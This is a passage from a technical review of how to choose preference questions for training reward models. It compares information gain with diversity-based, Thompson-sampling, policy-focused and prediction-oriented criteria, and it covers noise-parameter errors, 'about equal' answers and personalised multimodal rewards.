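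Over five runs, choosing questions by information gain was no better than choosing them at random on the Reddit summaries. It did better than random on a second test set of news article summaries, which the training questions did not cover. Using larger language models, with 70 and 140 billion parameters, still gave information gain no advantage on the Reddit test.

Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen by information gain were distinct. If the reward model is uncertain about one pair of summaries of a post, it is probably uncertain about other pairs for the same post too, so they all get high scores.

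Melo and colleagues' own method, BAL-PM, adds a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen:

$$\text{score}(Q) = \text{EIG}(Q) + \lambda\left[\log D(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{d}\right]$$

Here x is the list of d features that the frozen language model gives the prompt, and λ is the weight of the new term. D(x) is twice the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, for a fixed small k, so it is large where prompts are sparse. The number of chosen prompts at least as close to x as that neighbour is n(x). The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The new term comes from a standard way to estimate the entropy of a set of points, so maximising it spreads out the chosen prompts.

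With two features, for instance, a prompt with D = 1 contributes 0.29 if the program has chosen none of its neighbours, −0.21 if it has chosen one, and −0.46 if it has chosen two. Each drop is smaller with more features because the formula divides by d. The program computes all the distances once, before the first question. While it fills a batch, it keeps the information gains fixed and updates only the counts, which takes very little computation.

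BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer answers than random querying to predict the Reddit preferences equally well, and 68% fewer for the news summaries. The reduction for the Reddit preferences was nearly the same, 31% to 33%, with the two larger language models. BAL-PM also beat three methods that add randomness to the information gain to make batches more varied, including the one that raises each score to a power.

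Melo and colleagues report that both terms of the score contribute, so prompt diversity alone does not explain the saving. But the average post in this pool appears in six or seven questions, and random querying selects the same posts repeatedly as the dataset grows. This leaves a lot of repetition for the diversity term to reduce. The saving could be smaller with a pool in which every prompt is different.

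The new term could itself lead the program to choose nonsensical prompts, because these may be scattered widely across the feature space and so have few neighbours. Melo and colleagues expect better language models to reduce this problem. They did not train a language model with the resulting reward models, so their experiments do not show whether one could save those answers and still get equally good replies.

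### Infomax and Thompson sampling

A developer who wants a chatbot to give better replies may not need to know everything about a person's preferences. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared choosing questions to gain information with choosing them to find good replies. For each prompt, Google's small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate replies, and the program chose two for a simulated person to compare, collecting answers in batches of 32.

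The program represents its uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which has an extra input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives one plausible reward function, so drawing random values of the index replaces drawing posterior samples. The general design allows many kinds of index, but in this experiment it was a number from 1 to 10 that selected one of ten small heads on the frozen Gemini Nano, so the network was an ensemble. The same penalty as in *RewardUQ* kept the heads different.

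Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the two replies:

- **Passive exploration** takes two random replies from the language model. This is the random baseline.
- **Boltzmann exploration** draws two of the 100 replies at random but favours those with high predicted rewards. It uses a single head and no uncertainty estimates.
- **Infomax** draws 30 values of the index, computes the probability of each answer under each one, and picks the pair for which this probability has the highest variance.
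- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one value of the index and takes the reply with the highest reward under it. It then draws new values until one of them favours a different reply, and compares the two. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second reply at random.

Infomax is closely related to information gain but not the same. Double Thompson sampling has a different aim, which is to choose replies that are each the best according to some plausible reward function.

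The reward model picked the best of 100 new replies to each test prompt, and its score was the average probability that the simulated person would prefer that reply to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Averaged over five runs, infomax did very well at first but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 random comparisons with only about a tenth as many.

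Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax wastes questions on replies that cannot be the best. If two replies to a prompt are certainly poor but the heads disagree about which is worse, infomax may select that pair. Double Thompson sampling will not select it unless some head ranks one of the two replies first.

The test favours methods that ask about good replies, because it depends on how well the reward model ranks the best of 100 candidates, and a random pair includes the best candidate only 2% of the time. But Boltzmann exploration also concentrates on promising replies, and double Thompson sampling clearly beat it. The single head and the ensemble predicted individual answers about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting groups of answers together, which depends on how predictions vary from one head to another. This is evidence that the uncertainty estimates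 were useful.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about people. The simulated person was a reward model, based on the larger Gemini Pro, that agreed with human judgements in about three quarters of test comparisons. The program also trained on only the latest 3,200 answers, although the experiment ran to about 40,000. Earlier answers affected the heads only through their lasting effect on the weights, so the spread of the heads at best loosely approximated a posterior based on all the answers.

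### Mixing the two aims

Cercola and colleagues combine a search for good replies with a search for informative comparisons, using their Gaussian approximation to the last layer's posterior. Their method draws a sample from the posterior and takes the reply with the highest reward under that sample. It then chooses an opponent for that reply by a weighted mixture of two scores. The first is higher for strong opponents, and the second is higher for opponents whose predicted probability of winning has a high variance. With all the weight on the first score, the rule is similar to Thompson sampling, and with all the weight on the second, it chooses the opponent by disagreement.

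The baseline compares two random replies from the language model. A reward model trained on a large collection of preferences takes the place of the person. The test measures how often the new reward model predicts which of two replies is better:

| Choice of replies | Accuracy after 1,400 answers | Accuracy after 3,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| Opponent by variance only | 0.596 | 0.587 |
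| Equal mixture | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Opponent by strength only | 0.593 | 0.635 |

The first column of results averages three runs, and the second comes from a single run. Cercola and colleagues describe the best results as improvements of 6% and 14%, which are differences of 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points.

All the settings they tried beat the baseline at both numbers of answers, which is encouraging. But the baseline's accuracy fell when it received more than twice as many answers, so chance clearly has a large effect. With 500 test questions, sampling error alone moves one run's accuracy by about two points. They also picked the best mixture after seeing the results. The language model has only 70 million parameters, and none of the reward models got far above the 0.5 accuracy of random guessing.

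After 3,500 answers, the best setting gave the variance no weight in choosing an opponent. Cercola and colleagues think the reward model had less left to learn by then, so comparing strong replies was more useful than exploring. A single run is not enough to establish this, but the explanation is consistent with how infomax did well early and fell behind later.

### Questions with a doubtful winner

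Another aim is to predict which reply wins each comparison, without necessarily learning by how much. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule for this. For each comparison, the program estimates the difference between the two rewards and draws a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the winner is no longer in doubt, and the program leaves that comparison alone. Otherwise, the score is

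$$\text{score}(Q) = \text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

This is the distance by which the interval would have to shrink on each side before it no longer contained zero.

Information gain can rank the same questions in the opposite order. Suppose one comparison has an estimated difference of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an estimated difference of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the intervals extend two standard deviations each way, the first runs from 1 to 5 and the second from −0.3 to 0.7. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the first comparison −1 and the second 0.3, so it picks the second. Information gain picks the first, which is worth about 0.04 bits, compared with about 0.01 for the second. The program can already predict the winner of the first comparison, but its estimate of the size of the difference is less certain than for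 the second.

Zhao and Jun prove that asking mainly about comparisons whose winner is still in doubt can save many answers. In their example, each of d comparisons tests a separate feature. The difference in reward is a small number ε for one comparison and 1 for the rest. A rule that always asks about the comparison with the widest interval spreads its questions almost evenly, so the number of answers it needs grows roughly as d/ε². Their rule stops asking about the clear comparisons early, so its number grows roughly as d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

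They also tested the rule on human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic. The reward model was a linear head on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter language model, and the program asked 50 questions at a time. Over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when their rule chose the questions than when any of the five alternatives did, including random querying.

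The alternative closest to information gain was a D-optimal rule, based on the same criterion as Shen, Sun and Ton's *Reviving The Classics*. It did well early but then improved slowly. Entropy sampling started slowly but reached a final accuracy close to that of Zhao and Jun's rule.

Zhao and Jun attribute the D-optimal rule's slow finish to its not using the answers it collects. Their formula for the rule does use the answers a little, since it weights each comparison by the current model's predictions, but it has no term for whether the winner is still in doubt. Their own score includes both the width of the interval, which affects the D-optimal rule's choices, and the closeness of the two rewards, which is all that entropy sampling uses.

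In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight replies, and two larger reward models judged the choice. On average, Zhao and Jun's rule did better than every alternative. Its advantage over the D-optimal rule was among the smaller ones, and the confidence intervals for some of the differences included zero.

### Replies with a large gap

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more rules on a larger scale. They had 30 open language models reply to each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small heads on frozen features estimated each reply's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each rule then picked two replies per prompt, and a large language model judged which was better.

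Melikidze and colleagues used the heads only to choose the comparisons. Once the dataset was complete, they trained a new reward model on it and tested that model on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Separately, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on the same comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, and averaged its scores on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality.

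The table shows the improvement over the starting model. Based on repeated runs, Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 for the reward model or 0.008 for the fine-tuned model.

| Rule | Replies it compares | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Infomax | The pair with the widest interval for the answer | +0.297 | +0.016 |
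| Double Thompson sampling | Two that may be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Infomax was slightly better than random selection for the reward model, but by less than the threshold, and clearly worse for the fine-tuned model. This is not a fair test of information gain, because the infomax rule used here differs from both information gain and the 2024 version of infomax. It gives each reply its own interval of plausible rewards, then combines the extremes of the two replies' intervals as if their errors were unrelated.

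The heads can disagree about the reward of two nearly identical replies even if each head gives both the same reward. Every head then predicts a probability of 0.5 for "A", so the expected information gain is zero. But if each reply's interval extends 1 above and below the same estimate, the intervals allow a difference in reward anywhere from −2 to 2. The predicted probability of "A" then ranges from 0.12 to 0.88, and the rule gives the pair a high score. The variance rule of Dwaracherla and colleagues would score the pair at zero, because it compares the two replies under one head at a time.

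Double Thompson sampling did worse than random querying here, although it was the best method in the 2024 experiment. In 2024, the reward model had to find the best of 100 replies from one language model, and comparisons between strong replies were useful training for that, whereas RewardBench 2 tests reward models more generally. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling identified good replies but paired them with others of nearly the same quality, which they argue makes the judge's answer a weak training signal.

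The two best rules in the table, both new, are designed to pick pairs of replies that differ widely in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions, then takes the best reply under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which the first reply has the highest plausible probability of winning. A program that maximised information gain would skip many of these comparisons, because its reward model can already predict the answers.

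One reason they still help may be that the new reward model starts without what the heads have learned, so it can learn a lot from an answer that the heads can predict. Information gain measures the value of an answer to the model used to choose the question, but in this experiment a different model is trained on the answers. Questions with large gaps can also have high expected information gain, as in the earlier example where the best question had a 92% chance of one answer.

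Choosing comparisons saved more data for fine-tuning than for training reward models. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the two new rules gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match training on the full dataset, a saving of about a third. Melikidze and colleagues note that random pairs did well for reward models and suggest that variety matters more for them than a large gap.

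The results also depend on the judge, which scored each reply on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, then picked the reply with the higher average. When two replies are close, small errors in the scores can decide the winner, which favours rules that choose pairs with large gaps. People comparing two replies side by side may notice differences that separate scores miss, so close comparisons could be more useful with human annotators than they were here.

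## Can the criterion choose badly even with a perfect posterior?

Even if a program could instantly draw exact posterior samples for a large network, expected information gain could still lead it to ask poor questions. The answers may reduce uncertainty about parts of the reward that never affect what the robot does. The score also relies on a model of how the person answers, which may be inaccurate.

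### Learning things that don't matter

Suppose a car will only drive in town. The program doesn't know whether the owner prefers a long or short distance to the car ahead in town, or whether they prefer to drive fast or slowly on motorways. All four combinations are equally likely. The owner feels more strongly about motorways, so their answer would match their preference 95% of the time for a motorway question and 90% for a town question.

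| Question | Information about the reward (bits) | Information about how to drive in town (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed | 0.71 | 0 |
| Distance in town traffic | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The program asks about motorways first because that question has the higher expected information gain, but the answer makes no difference to how the car will drive. Repeating the question would have an expected gain of only 0.17 bits, so the program asks about town traffic next. It wastes one question here, and would waste ten if the reward included ten tastes that were just as strong and just as irrelevant.

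Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, criticise information gain because many parameter settings can produce the same reward, and many rewards can produce the same behaviour. With exact samples, only the second is a problem. Differences between parameter settings that produce the same reward, such as the order of a network's hidden units, don't affect the score. But rewards that lead to the same behaviour can still predict different answers, as the two motorway tastes do.

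### Comparing policies that might be best

One alternative is to choose questions by how much they reveal about which policy is best, where a policy is a rule for what the robot does in each situation. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) considered this in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, but saw two difficulties. The program would need a probability for every possible policy, which takes too much computation. It would also use questions to choose between policies that are almost equally good.

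Their method looks at differences in return instead:

1. Draw several rewards from the posterior and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference:

$$Q = \arg\max_{Q}\; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\,;\; y \mid Q\big)$$

Here G(π) is the expected return of policy π, and I is mutual information. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps through a small maze, and it can ask the person to rate an apple, a cob of corn, a cherry and a pear. Two policies might be best, and both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn.

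Suppose that one policy collects the apple and the other the corn, and that the robot's uncertainty about each food's value and the noise in each rating both have variance 1. Each of the four ratings then gives 0.5 bits about the reward. Rating the apple or the corn gives 0.21 bits about the difference in value between the policies, and rating the cherry or the pear gives none.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated feedback. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the program received ratings of short clips. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings, which is how much less return the learned policy earned than a policy trained on the true reward.

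| How the program chose clips | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| Policy differences, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| Policy differences, policies updated once | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

Choosing questions by expected information about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. It led the program to ask about the whole corridor, while the new method first asked about clips near the robot's starting position and moved on as the learned policy improved. For the swimming robot, the new method found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

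The benefit was smaller in the simulated car task with four features, where the new method did only slightly better than choosing questions by information about the reward. Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural reward models, using a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and tested it on eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons. On average, it learned good policies faster than random querying or information about the reward. It was clearly better on a hopping task, about the same on a walking task, and worse than random querying on a few tasks, including one with a running robot. Some of this variation may come from differences in the available clips, since the new method also drew clips from its candidate policies.

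Finding a policy for each sampled reward takes much more computation, because each one requires solving a whole control problem. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours with frequent updates, compared with two or three hours for the simpler methods. The neural version took about 80 hours instead of 20. That may be acceptable when a person answers questions over several weeks, but not when they are waiting for the next question.

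### Asking until the plausible rewards agree

Ellis and colleagues let the designer define which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies an alignment function f(θ, θ′), which is high if two rewards lead to the same results. Ideally, the program would choose questions that make its samples agree with the true reward. It doesn't know the true reward, so it uses a second posterior sample in its place. The score is the expected agreement between two samples after the answer:

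$$\text{score}(Q) = \sum_{y} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[P(y \mid Q,\theta)\,P(y \mid Q,\theta')\,f(\theta,\theta')\big]}{P(y \mid Q)}$$

The formula uses only samples from the current posterior. The two answer probabilities in the numerator reweight each pair of samples by Bayes' rule, so the program doesn't have to draw new samples for each possible answer.

For the car, let f be 1 if two rewards imply the same driving in town and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two samples agree with probability 0.5, and the motorway question doesn't change this. After the town question, one taste in town traffic has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so two samples agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With this f, the program correctly asks the town question first.

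In practice the choice of f is harder. Ellis and colleagues tried three versions:

- The first checks whether each reward gives a high probability to the answers that the other predicts, over a chosen set of questions.
- The second uses EPIC, a published distance between reward functions that ignores differences that cannot change which policy is best.
- The third compares the probabilities that a person with each reward would assign to a chosen set of trajectories, if picking from all of them at once.

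The questions or trajectories in the first and third versions should resemble the situations where the designer will use the reward. Information gain is a special case of the formula, with f equal to the logarithm of the posterior probability of one reward, but the connection is only formal because this f no longer compares two rewards.

In all three experiments, the questions came from one setting and the learned reward was tested in another. The first used artificial data with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the test. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon while feeding a patient, and the test used a different make of arm. In the third, a reward for writing quality was learned from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and tested on a forum about philosophy. The true rewards were random weightings of measures such as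 sentiment and readability, and simulated people answered the questions.

The new criterion beat information gain in all three settings, with 50 or 100 runs per experiment. The effect of the choice of f was less predictable. In the Reddit experiment, the version based on predicted answers did best even on the measure that the third version was designed to improve.

These tests give the new criterion an advantage, since it had examples from the test setting and information gain did not. They also lack a comparison with random querying, so they don't show how many answers the method saves overall. Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to deep networks for future work. With exact posterior samples, the formula would apply unchanged, but it averages over pairs of samples, so 100 samples give 10,000 ordered pairs for every question, compared with 100 individual predictions for information gain.

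### Information about future answers

A third approach measures what an answer reveals about other answers. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, call this expected predictive information gain. The designer specifies a distribution of target questions Q\*, which are the ones the reward model should eventually predict well. The score is

$$\text{EPIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\big[\,I(y\,;\,y^* \mid Q, Q^*)\,\big]$$

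where y is the answer to the candidate question and y\* is the answer to a target question. For each target, the program averages the probability of every combination of the two answers over the posterior samples. If the answers are independent in this average, the candidate reveals nothing about the target.

In the car example, suppose the target is another question about town traffic, which the owner also answers correctly 90% of the time. The answers to the two town questions match with probability 0.82, so one answer gives 0.32 bits of information about the other. The motorway question gives no information about the target. If half of the target questions were about motorways, the scores would be 0.16 bits for the town question and 0.27 for the motorway question, and the program would ask about motorways first.

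Predictive information gain can never exceed ordinary information gain, because the first answer can inform the program about the second only through the reward. But the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove this with a Gaussian process, where the program has to predict a function on the interval from 0 to 1 but measures it at widely spaced points far from that interval. Each measurement gives about 0.5 bits about the function. As the program adds measurements and spaces them further apart, the total information gain grows without limit, while the information about the function between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

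Large pools make this worse because they contain more unusual items, which often have a high information gain. In a two-dimensional classification problem with a pool of 100,000 points, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that selecting points by information gain did far worse than selecting them at random over 100 runs, while selecting by predictive information gain did well. Selecting by information gain kept picking points at the edges of the data. The pool came from the same distribution as the test set, so this failure can happen without any change between training and use. Pools of preference questions can easily contain 100,000 items.

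They also tested image classification with a neural network and dropout samples. Predictive information gain had its largest advantage when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. It kept most of that advantage without access to the target distribution, using targets drawn from the pool instead. On three standard datasets it beat or matched information gain. None of these tests involved preferences, where each item is a pair and the noise depends on the gap between two returns.

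*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces this idea to one of the criteria that MacKay proposed in 1992. It also examines a compromise that still measures information about the parameters but discounts anything irrelevant to a given test set. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) criticizes the predictive criterion for leaving out what a measurement reveals about a model's hyperparameters, such as the setting that controls how quickly a Gaussian process can vary.

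Predictive information gain depends only on predicted answers, so a program may be able to compute it without sampling the parameters. *When, Where, How* (2026) computes it with a foundation model for tables, a network that takes labelled examples as input and predicts the labels of new ones without further training. To score a candidate, the program adds it to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how the predictions for the targets change. The method works on rows of a table, but a network that took a person's past comparisons as input could in principle score preference questions the same way.

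### Choosing which demonstration to request

The choice of target also matters when the person demonstrates a task instead of comparing options. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and in the active version the program chooses where each demonstration starts. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), scores each starting point by how much the demonstration should reveal about the reward. There are too many possible demonstrations to list, so the program samples rewards, simulates demonstrations for each, and compares each demonstration's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability across rewards.

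A later paper by Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares this score with one aimed at the robot's policy. The new score is the information that a demonstration gives about which actions in each state are better than the robot's planned action by more than a small tolerance.

Bajgar and colleagues show that a simpler target, the robot's total regret, can fail completely. Suppose a robot can take a safe action with a return of 0, or one of two others with returns of +50 and −100, but it doesn't know which is which. It takes the safe action because picking either of the others has an expected return of −25. Its regret is then certainly 50. Since no demonstration can add information about the regret, the program never requests the one that would show which action has the return of +50.

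They tested both scores on grids of squares with random rewards, using 16 random instances of each grid. The score aimed at the policy did much better on a grid of 100 squares with only two possible starting points. When each demonstration was a single action, it reached zero regret after about 50 demonstrations. The two scores did about equally well on regret and uncertainty about the reward on a grid of 64 squares where the robot could start anywhere.

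The policy score also comes with a proof that it eventually finds a reliable policy even if the person makes mistakes, but the guarantee is very loose. For the grid of 100 squares, with a 10% allowed chance of failure, the upper limit is about 360 billion demonstrations, compared with about 50 in the experiment.

### When information about the whole reward is worth having

The grid results suggest that the right target depends on how widely the designer will use the reward. A robot that starts from two known squares visits few others, so most information about the reward is irrelevant to it. If it can start anywhere, nearly all of the reward matters, and the two targets almost coincide. The form of the model matters too. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that in linear models, learning about the parameters usually improves all of the model's predictions. This may be why Lindner and colleagues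 gained so little in the car task, where the reward has only four weights.

Choosing questions for information about the reward also has the practical advantage that the program needs no description of the later task. If the owner of the town car starts commuting by motorway, a program that asked only about town traffic has to start asking again. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit. They designed it for a single environment, and the reward model it produces may not generalise to others. They suggest using a distribution of environments as the target.

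A narrow target can also be wrong from the start. The candidate policies come from the program's current beliefs, and a robot in training often does things nobody anticipated. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, reward models failed when the player later behaved in ways that no question had covered. A designer who is unsure about the later task can choose a broad set of target questions, but broadening the set brings the criterion closer to ordinary information gain.

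### A wrong noise parameter

All of these criteria rely on an answer model to predict the person's answers. If that model is wrong, exact samples don't help, because they come from the wrong posterior.

Suppose two equally likely reward functions favour opposite options, each by a return gap of 1. The parameter β sets how reliably a person's answers follow the reward. If β is 7, the person nearly always picks the better option, and the question's expected information gain is 0.99 bits. If β is 1, they pick the worse option 27% of the time, and the expected gain is 0.16 bits.

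A wrong β can change the questions' scores by different factors and reverse their ranking, so that the program asks the wrong one. Suppose there are four equally likely rewards and two questions. The "close" question divides the rewards two against two, with a return gap of 1. The "obvious" question divides them three against one, with a gap of 5.

| Question | Value if β = 7 (bits) | Value if β = 1 (bits) |
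|---|---|---|
| Close, two against two | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Obvious, three against one | 0.81 | 0.76 |

A program that assumes β = 7 asks the close question. If the person's β is actually 1, that question is expected to give about a fifth as much information as the other one. Overestimating β therefore makes the program ask people to choose between options they can barely tell apart, which is the problem that information gain is meant to solve.

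A wrong assumed β also distorts the update after each answer. With two opposite rewards, a gap of 1 and an assumed β of 7, a single answer raises the probability of the reward it favours to 0.999. If the true β is 1, that reward is the wrong one 27% of the time. An assumed β that is too low slows learning instead. With an assumed β of 1, the program needs three matching answers to reach a probability of 0.95, even if the person almost never makes mistakes. Random querying has the same update errors, but information gain also uses the resulting posterior to choose the next question.

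How long a wrong β does harm depends on the reward model. A network that can produce rewards of any size can compensate by learning larger or smaller ones, so the wrong β acts like a poor prior and does most of its harm in the first few questions. The model can't compensate this way if the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards, for example by fixing the length of the weight vector.

### Letting people say "about equal"

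Some of the noise arises because the program forces a choice. A person who sees no difference between two clips has to guess, and the program can't distinguish the guess from a real preference. The answer model that Bıyık and colleagues use for a third answer, "about equal", is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta - (R(A) - R(B))}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \big(e^{2\delta} - 1\big)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

where δ is the smallest difference that the person notices, and swapping A and B gives the formula for P(B). If δ is 0, "about equal" has a probability of zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With δ = 1, the probabilities change with the return gap as follows:

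| Return gap in favour of A | "A" | "About equal" | "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The third answer, "about equal", is most useful when the program needs to find out whether the person cares at all. Suppose the two clips are equally good under one reward, and A is better by 3 under another, equally likely reward. The expected information gain is 0.21 bits with a forced choice and 0.31 bits with the third answer and δ = 1. If instead A is better by 1 under one reward and B is better by 1 under the other, the third answer raises the gain only from 0.16 bits to 0.18.

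In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, people consistently gave fewer wrong answers when they could say that the options were about equal. Allowing this answer gives the designer another parameter to get right. The model also covers only questions with two options, because with three or more the person would have to say which ones are about equal.

### Learning the noise along with the reward

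A program can treat β and δ as unknown and learn them from the answers, including answers to repeated questions. When the return gap is 1, a person with β = 1 contradicts their earlier answer 39% of the time, while a person with β = 7 does so only 0.2% of the time. Repeating questions works only if people judge the options afresh each time, because someone who remembers their first answer will appear more reliable than they are.

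Bıyık and colleagues derive two scores for this case. The first calculates how much information an answer would give about the reward if the noise parameters were known, then averages this over their plausible values. This requires a separate set of reward samples for every value, so 100 values with 100 samples each means 10,000 samples. The second score measures the information an answer would give about the reward and the noise parameters together, which takes much less computation.

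Neither score exactly measures the information an answer gives about the reward. In the earlier example, two rewards favour opposite options by 1. If β is equally likely to be 7 or 1, the answer gives 0.43 bits about the reward, but both scores are 0.57 bits. The extra 0.15 bits (calculated before rounding) are about how the reward and β are related. They may become useful, since a later answer that reveals β would also show how much to trust this one, but until then they don't help the program identify what the person wants.

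In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used the second score with an unknown δ between 0 and 2. Having to learn δ slowed the program down, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the extra option.

### People who want different things

A larger error in the answer model is to assume that everyone has the same reward. Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer detailed replies and half prefer short ones, and each user picks their preferred style 95% of the time. A program that fits one reward to everyone's answers will give both styles the same reward. Once it has enough answers, every posterior sample gives a probability of 0.5 that a user will pick a detailed reply over a short one. The expected information gain from asking a new user to compare the two is then zero, even though their answer would show which style they prefer.

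One solution is a multimodal reward, which consists of several reward functions and the share of people who follow each:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, P(A \succ B \mid \theta_k)$$

Here α_k is the share of group k, and θ_k denotes the parameters of its reward. Vivek Myers and colleagues took this approach in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), where they asked people to rank several trajectories instead of comparing two.

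Rankings help because separate comparisons may not reveal the groups. Suppose half of the people rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But B never comes first in a full ranking, whereas among indifferent people it would come first a third of the time. Another solution is to record which answers came from the same person, so that a program can discover that people who prefer A to B here also prefer B to C.

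Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use answers grouped by person. They give the reward model an extra input z, a short list of numbers that represents the user. A second network, the encoder, takes several answers from one user and produces a probability distribution over that user's z. They train both networks together to maximise

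$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \text{answers})}\big[\log P(y \mid Q, z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{answers})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior. The first term is higher if the reward model predicts the user's answers well with the encoder's z. The second term keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior unless the answers justify a difference.

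Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so different users' rewards can end up on very different scales. This makes it harder to train one policy for all users. To address this, Poddar and colleagues limit the size of the rewards with a method based on classifying pairs.

When a new user arrives, the trained networks stay fixed, and the program chooses questions to learn about z. The formula for expected information gain stays the same, with z in place of the network's parameters.

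For the chatbot, comparing a detailed reply with a short one now has an expected information gain of 0.71 bits instead of zero. One answer identifies the user's group with 95% probability, and a second matching answer raises this to 99.7%. Sampling is also easy, because the program draws a few numbers from the encoder's distribution instead of sampling a posterior over thousands or millions of weights. After each answer, it runs the encoder again without retraining anything.

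Poddar and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot tasks and two language tasks with conflicting preferences. They report that on the robot tasks, choosing questions actively let the method adapt to a new user with significantly fewer answers. On the language tasks, its reward models predicted rewards 10% to 25% better than existing methods.

The saving applies only to new users. Training the networks first requires several answers from each of many people, and asking about z doesn't shorten that stage. Because the networks stay fixed, the program also ignores any uncertainty about their weights. If a new user wants something that no value of z can represent, the program may assign high probability to the closest taste that z can represent, and no question will score highly for revealing the mistake.
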